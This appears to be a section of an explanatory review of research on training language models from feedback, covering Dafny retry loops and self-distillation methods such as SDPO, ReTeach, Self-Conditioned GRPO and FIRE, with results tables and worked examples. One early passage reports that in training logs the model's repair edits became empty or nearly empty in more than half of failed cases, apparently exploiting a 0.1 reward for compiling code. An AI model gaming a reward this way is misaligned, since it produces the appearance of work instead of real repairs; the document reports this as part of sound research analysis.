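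Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model inside such a loop. The model got four attempts per problem, and each retry prompt contained the problem, the latest failed program and Dafny's error report. Success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75^(t − 1), which is 1 on the first attempt and about 0.42 on the fourth. The share of new problems solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end.

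The thesis compares this with the 9.7% from an earlier run that allowed only one attempt. But that run used a 7-billion-parameter model, a different reward and different training software, and its reward reached 24.7% before declining. Tan acknowledges that the comparison cannot show how much the feedback contributed.

The logs from the loop are more informative, and they show very little repair:

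| | Training logs | Validation logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problem attempts logged | 800 | 320 |
| Solved on the first attempt | 242 | 87 |
| Solved after a failed attempt | 14 | 3 |
| Never solved | 544 | 230 |

On the validation problems, the model repaired only 3 of the 233 programs that failed at first (1.3%). Training in the retry loop had mainly improved its first attempts. In the training logs, the model's edits later became empty or nearly empty in more than half of the cases where the first attempt failed. The reward may have encouraged this, because a program that compiled but failed verification still earned 0.1, and a nearly empty edit can compile.

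Some repairs succeeded. In one example, the model's first program for finding the largest number in a list did not state enough about each pass through the loop for Dafny to complete the proof. On the fourth attempt, the model stated separately that the current maximum is in the part of the list already checked and that nothing in that part exceeds it. Dafny could then prove the result.

Tan had more success with a structured repair process in Lean. Repairing the whole proof directly from error messages solved 46.2% of a pilot set. Using the same model, a system that also divided each proof into smaller goals and used a separate proof reviser solved 69.2%.

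## What should a model be shown when it learns from a failed attempt?

Feedback can help a model correct an attempt, but it usually doesn't change the model, which may repeat the mistake on the next problem. *Self-distillation* trains a model to write what it would have written with the feedback, even when it isn't given any. The result depends on what the feedback contains, which could be an error message, a correct solution, a critique of each step, or only the fact that the answer was wrong.

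### One model as student and teacher

In self-distillation, the same model plays two roles. The *student* receives only the question, while the *teacher* receives the question and the feedback. Training has four steps:

1. The student answers a question.
2. A verifier, a critic or a test program provides feedback on the answer.
3. The teacher goes through the student's answer and records how likely it would have been to write each token.
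4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher does not write an answer of its own in step 3, so this takes only one pass over the existing text. Each token then gets the advantage

advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

where both probabilities depend on the same preceding tokens.

Suppose the student has to find the area of a circle with radius 3 and starts with 2πr. The feedback explains that this is the formula for the circumference. The student gave the token "2" a probability of 0.2, but the teacher gives it only 0.05. The advantage is log 0.05 − log 0.2, or about −1.39, so training makes the token less likely. If the probability of starting with "π" is 0.3 for the student and 0.8 for the teacher, that token has an advantage of about +0.98, even though the student didn't start with it. A token with a probability of 0.9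 in both roles has an advantage of 0.

Self-distillation gives each token its own value, whereas GRPO gives each response a single score. It does this without a separate PRM, and it can learn even when every response in a group fails. However, a negative advantage shows only that the feedback made a token less likely. The token may be a mistake, or the teacher may have worded the step differently.

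### Error messages, solutions and the original attempt

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version of the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In one example, Qwen3-8B writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities drop around where the program sets the end of the list and hardly change elsewhere. The feedback contains no corrected program, so the model itself identified which tokens to change.

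The main experiment used 131 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The teacher could receive the test output, such as an error message, and a sample solution. The sample solution was another attempt by the same model that had passed the tests, so the method needed no outside reference solution. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

Hübotter and colleagues then varied what the teacher received. The table shows the teacher's accuracy before training, how often its new program produced the same output as the failed one, and the student's accuracy after a slightly shorter training run.

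| Teacher receives | Teacher's accuracy | Same output as before | Student after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test output | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| Sample solution | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

Adding the test output to a sample solution made almost no difference to the teacher's own accuracy, but it raised the student's by nearly six points. A teacher that solves more problems is therefore not always better at correcting the student. The test output shows what went wrong in the student's attempt, and it is available even when every attempt in the group fails and there is no sample solution.

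Showing the teacher the original attempt did harm. It tended to write much the same program again, and the student's responses became less varied.

These accuracies come from the same problems the model trained on. Training used half of the tests for each problem, and the final score used all of them. A separate experiment used held-out questions in science and tool use. The only feedback the model received in that experiment was right-or-wrong verdicts and the sample solutions. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better in biology with both models tested.

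The method also needs a model that can use feedback. On the programming problems, SDPO beat GRPO by a large margin with Qwen3-8B and by a small margin with the smallest Qwen3 models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

For very hard problems, training on the feedback can work better than keeping it in the prompt. Hübotter and colleagues took nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and trained the model on one problem at a time, updating it after every 16 attempts. This training found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for retries with the feedback in the prompt. The retries had to drop their oldest feedback after about a thousand attempts because the prompt was full, whereas training stores its effects in the model. The teacher initially never succeeded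 on most of these problems, so its feedback on single tokens was useful even though it could not write a solution.

### A critique that follows the student's own steps

A worked solution would seem to be the most informative feedback for a mathematics problem. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared it with a critique of the student's own steps. They trained Qwen3-1.7B in three ways:

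- with GRPO, using a reward for a right final answer and no other feedback;
- with self-distillation, where the teacher received the reference solution;
- with self-distillation, where the teacher received a step-by-step critique of the student's attempt.

QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote the critiques and did not change during training. QwQ had the reference solution, so the experiment compares two ways of presenting a reference rather than feedback with and without a reference.

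The critic first decides which of four situations applies. If the attempt is correct, the critic copies it. If the answer is right but an important step lacks a justification, the critic copies the attempt and adds the justification. If the student ran out of space, the critic condenses the work so far and finishes it. If the answer is wrong, the critic copies everything before the first error, replaces the wrong step and continues to the right answer in the student's notation.

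Kara and Ersoy tested each model on 30 problems, with 12 responses to each. The table shows the average accuracy, the share of problems where the most common answer was right, and the share with at least one right answer.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Most common answer right | At least one right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right or wrong (GRPO) | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
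| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The critique's lead over the reference solution in average accuracy is equal to 19 more correct responses out of 360. The lead is four problems in the second column and one in the last.

The comparison has limits besides the small test. Kara and Ersoy saved each model at up to seven points in training and, for each measure separately, reported the best result on the test problems. This makes every figure somewhat too high. At the end of training, the self-distilled models led GRPO by only about 8 points in average accuracy. The paper gives no score for the model before training, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from learning from feedback and how much from poor training with GRPO.

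The choice of problems also favoured self-distillation. Kara and Ersoy kept only problems that the small model solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts, because they expected self-distillation to be most useful on hard problems. On problems this hard, GRPO gets no signal from many of its groups. The 16-point gap should not be expected on easier problems.

### Why a reference solution can penalise correct steps

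A reference solution usually differs from the student's in method or wording. Suppose the reference for the area of a circle with radius 2 begins "Area = πr²", while the student begins by noting that r² is 4. Reading the reference makes the teacher assign a higher probability to starting with "Area". The probability of starting with "r²" might fall from 0.3 to 0.1, which gives that token an advantage of −1.10, although the step is correct. A critique that repeats the student's opening might instead raise the probability to 0.6, for an advantage of +0.69.

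Kara and Ersoy plotted the advantages for individual solutions. Nearly all the tokens of a fully correct attempt got negative values when the teacher was given the reference solution, but positive values when it was given the critique. When an attempt contained an error, the critique produced positive values before the error and a sharp drop near it, while the reference produced negative values throughout. The reference had this effect even though the prompt told the teacher to write a fresh solution and to use the reference only to make sure that solution was correct.

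The plots also showed that the critic has to be careful about what it copies:

| Critique | Advantages in correct steps | Advantages at the error |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the steps correct but does not repeat them | Mostly negative | (The example had no error) |
| Repeats the whole attempt, then corrects it | Positive | Mostly positive |
| Repeats the attempt up to the error, then gives the right step | Positive | Strongly negative |

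When a passage resembles one earlier in the prompt, language models tend to continue it the same way. If the critique quotes a wrong step, the teacher becomes more likely to write that step again, even when a correction follows. Kara and Ersoy suggest that this copying comes from *induction heads*, model components that match the current text to earlier text and repeat what came next. They did not test that explanation directly, but copying would also explain the result Hübotter and colleagues got when they gave the teacher the original attempt.

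### When the critic or the reference is wrong

A critique aligned with the student's steps reinforces everything the critic approves, including mistakes. One of Kara and Ersoy's published examples asks for every function that satisfies an equation. The student correctly answers that f(n) = 1 is the only one, but its proof that there are no others is invalid. The proof reduces the equation to a simpler one and asserts that any other solution must be a multiple of log₂ n, but such multiples do not satisfy the simpler equation either. The critic called the attempt "fully correct" and copied it. Judged by its reasoning, the attempt is a false positive, and training then made the invalid argument more likely. The reference solution's own argument on this point is very vague, so it could not have helped much.

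In another example, the student had to find how many solutions the equation 2x + 3y = 763 has. The student assumed that x and y could be any integers and answered that there are infinitely many. The reference answer is 127, because it counts only non-negative integers, a condition missing from the question. The critic marked the student's step as an error for ignoring that condition. Careful alignment with the student's reasoning cannot prevent this kind of mistake, because the critic judges that reasoning against the reference.

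### Reflecting without a reference

Many problems have no worked solution, and a capable critic may be too expensive to run on every attempt. In *ReTeach* (Tang, Li and Yu, 2026), the teacher works out its own feedback from right-or-wrong verdicts. If the student's answer is wrong, the teacher receives the failed attempt, writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and tries the problem itself. If that fails too, it reflects on both attempts and tries once more. The teacher then scores the student's original answer token by token, with the failed attempts and its latest reflection as context, but not a successful retry.

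In one example, the student has to count pairs of different numbers from 1 to 13 whose product is a perfect square. It finds (2, 8), (3, 12) and (4, 9). The teacher is told only that the final answer is wrong, but its reflection identifies the missing pairs, (1, 4) and (1, 9), both of which contain a 1.

Tang and colleagues sort the student's answers into three groups. In most of their experiments, answers that were right from the start get half of the total weight, and answers that the teacher corrected get the other half. Answers that the teacher could not correct get no weight in mathematics and science, because there is no evidence that the reflection was good. In tool use they get a small weight, which improved the results. Many of those answers were almost right, but an exact-match checker rejected them because of differences in optional settings.

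The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs. The "Reference solution" column shows ordinary self-distillation, which Tang and colleagues could test only in mathematics because the other datasets have no worked solutions.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Reference solution | ReTeach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 76.9% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
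| HMMT 2025 | 44.7% | 46.1% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Physics | 59.8% | 62.0% | – | 64.2% |
| Materials science | 64.9% | 68.9% | – | 69.2% |
| Tool use | 57.9% | 60.9% | – | 62.7% |
| Average of all six | 61.9% | 64.1% | – | 65.5% |

ReTeach beat GRPO on every test, but its leads of 0.1 points on AIME 2025 and 0.3 in materials science were much smaller than the variation between runs. Tang and colleagues also chose the weight for uncorrected answers by comparing scores on these same tests, which gives ReTeach a small advantage.

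Reflection seems to help slightly. On the physics test, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 62.9% when the teacher retried without writing a reflection first. Accuracy was 63.5% with one round of reflection and 64.4% with three.

A successful retry is also weaker evidence of a good reflection than it appears. The physics and materials questions have four options, and the teacher is prompted not to repeat a rejected answer, so guessing alone would correct two-thirds of the wrong answers within two tries. ReTeach would count these lucky guesses as corrections and give the reflections full weight.

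ReTeach works even with the failed attempts in the teacher's context, which is a little surprising because copying should make their errors more likely. The instruction to avoid the rejected answers may counteract that effect, or copying may be one reason the gains are small. Tang and colleagues did not test a version without the attempts.

The teacher also has to change more slowly than the student. When Tang and colleagues updated the teacher to match the student after every step, the student was no better than before training. Hübotter and colleagues got 36.1% accuracy with a teacher that matched the student exactly and 48.8% with one that never changed. Both teams got their best results from teachers that changed gradually.

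### A right answer does not certify the reasoning

SDPO can use the model's own successful attempts as sample solutions. In *Learning from Own Solutions*, Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that the verifier checks only the final result of these attempts. The reasoning may contain detours, lucky steps or mistakes, and self-distillation teaches the student to imitate those too.

Shan and colleagues also raise a mathematical objection. If several attempts pass, each one creates a slightly different teacher, and the student's best match is an average of them, which they argue need not correspond to any real solution. Suppose two correct solutions to 2x + 4 = 10 begin differently, one with "2x = 6" and the other with "subtract 4 from both sides". If each teacher gives its own opening a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the student's target is 0.5 for each. An average can fail to match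 any real solution, but this one looks harmless because the student can continue correctly from either opening. Their objection about flawed reasoning seems stronger.

Their method, Self-Conditioned GRPO, uses the teacher only to decide which tokens matter. The reward still determines whether training encourages or discourages a response. For each token, the method measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change when the model sees another successful attempt. If D is the size of that change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the token's usual advantage is multiplied by

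weight = D ÷ (D + c)

where c is set so that about three-quarters of the tokens get a weight below 0.5. With c = 0.05, a token with D = 0.15 has a weight of 0.75, and one with D = 0.005 has a weight of 0.09. In a correct response with an advantage of +1.73, the two tokens get +1.30 and +0.16.

If every attempt in a group fails, the method gives a small bonus to attempts that differ from a randomly chosen failure. If exactly one attempt or every attempt succeeds, it uses ordinary GRPO.

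| Test | GRPO | Self-Conditioned GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 34.2% | 42.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.6% | 43.2% |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 12.5% | 22.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 68.9% | 77.9% |

Shan and colleagues also tried five ways of adding the same teacher's signal to GRPO as a separate training target. All five scored below GRPO on LiveCodeBench, between 34.4% and 39.1%. These results support their case against imitating successful attempts, but their test of SDPO does not. Restricted to the same information, SDPO reached 41.5%, below their method but above GRPO. Self-distillation from verified attempts therefore doesn't always fail, and whether it works evidently depends on the details of the method.

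Self-Conditioned GRPO does not solve the problem of lucky guesses either, and could make it worse. Suppose one accepted solution uses 2πr for the area of a circle with radius 2, and another uses πr². If the teacher is given the sound solution, its predictions will differ sharply from the student's at the wrong formula, so those tokens get a high weight. But the reward for the lucky guess is positive, so training would reinforce the wrong formula more than the rest of the solution. SDPO has a similar weakness, because when an attempt succeeds, the teacher is given that same attempt as the sample solution. All the experiments with these methods measure final answers or completed tasks, so they don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

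### Measuring what each part of the feedback contributes

Feedback often has several parts, and one of them may dominate the training signal. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs*, measure the influence of each part by leaving it out. Their method, FIRE, divides the feedback on a wrong answer into four parts:

| Part | Example for an answer of 40 |
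|---|---|
| Verifier result | The answer is wrong and should be 42 |
| Parser record | The program found one final answer and read it as 40 |
| Verifier provenance | The checker compared the two answers as numbers |
| Format diagnostics | The final line has the required form |

The teacher scores the student's answer once with all four parts, and once more without each of them. If g is the change that the full feedback would make to the student's output scores at a token, and g₋ⱼ is the change without part j, the influence of that part is

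influence of part j = |g − g₋ⱼ|²

FIRE intervenes only if the full change is larger than a limit, which is

limit = √(1 − sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens)

The limit shrinks further when the learning rate is high. If the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the limit is about 0.68. If it gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the limit is 0.20, so feedback can change a confident prediction less at each step.

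Suppose the limit is 0.68, or 0.46 when squared, and the full change has a squared size of 0.92. Half of that squared size is excess, so FIRE multiplies each influence by 0.5. Suppose also that the verifier result has an influence of 0.6, the parser record 0.2 and the other parts none. The weights are then 0.46 for the full feedback, 0.30 for the feedback without the verifier result and 0.10 for the feedback without the parser record, or 53%, 35% and 12% of their total. FIRE combines the three teachers in these proportions, then scales the change down if it still exceeds the limit.

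This procedure reduces the effect of an influential part whether it is helpful or harmful. The verifier result contains the right answer, so it could easily be both the most influential part and the most useful one. Lee and colleagues do not report which part had the most influence or which improved accuracy most, so a developer cannot use their results to decide what to put in the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues trained a separate student with each kind of context, so their experiment is more informative for that decision.

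FIRE made training more stable. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged 67.0% accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 60.7% for self-distillation with unmodified feedback. With a 14-billion-parameter model and harder questions, the scores were 55.6% and 53.7%. Most of the benefit probably comes from limiting the size of the changes. When the small model was tested at higher learning rates, the full method scored 63.8%. Accuracy fell to 61.9% without the measurement of separate parts and to 59.0% without the final scaling. Each of the small model's tests had only 192 questions, and results varied by several points between runs.

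### What each method needs and gains

The methods differ in what they require besides the student's attempts. The gains are in percentage points and come from different models and tests.

| Method | What it needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO, Hübotter and colleagues | Test output or successful attempts | 7.6 over GRPO in programming |
| Reference solution, Kara and Ersoy | A worked solution to each problem | 10.8 over GRPO |
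| Step-by-step critique, Kara and Ersoy | A worked solution and a strong critic | 16.1 over GRPO |
| ReTeach, Tang and colleagues | Verdicts and up to two retries by the teacher | 1.4 over GRPO |
| Self-Conditioned GRPO, Shan and colleagues | Verdicts on a group of attempts | 8.1 over GRPO |
| FIRE, Lee and colleagues | Feedback in separate parts, including the right answer | 6.3 over unmodified feedback |

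The size of a gain depends heavily on the experiment. Three of the papers compare GRPO with self-distillation from a reference in mathematics, and they disagree even about which is better:

| Experiment | Teacher receives | Self-distillation | GRPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kara and Ersoy | Reference solution | 30.6% | 19.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Reference solution | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Shan and colleagues | Reference answer only | 27.9% | 37.9% |

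Kara and Ersoy used problems that the policy rarely solved, which puts GRPO at a disadvantage. Shan and colleagues gave the teacher only the final answer in mathematics, and their learning rate for self-distillation was a fifth of Kara and Ersoy's. These differences could explain part of the disagreement.

The methods also add different amounts of work to training. Self-Conditioned GRPO made each training step 2% slower in mathematics and 13% slower in programming. ReTeach has to generate new attempts whenever the student fails, and the step-by-step critique requires running a 32-billion-parameter model on every attempt. A reference solution takes less work in the long run because developers can reuse it each time the student tries the problem, while a critique applies to only one attempt.
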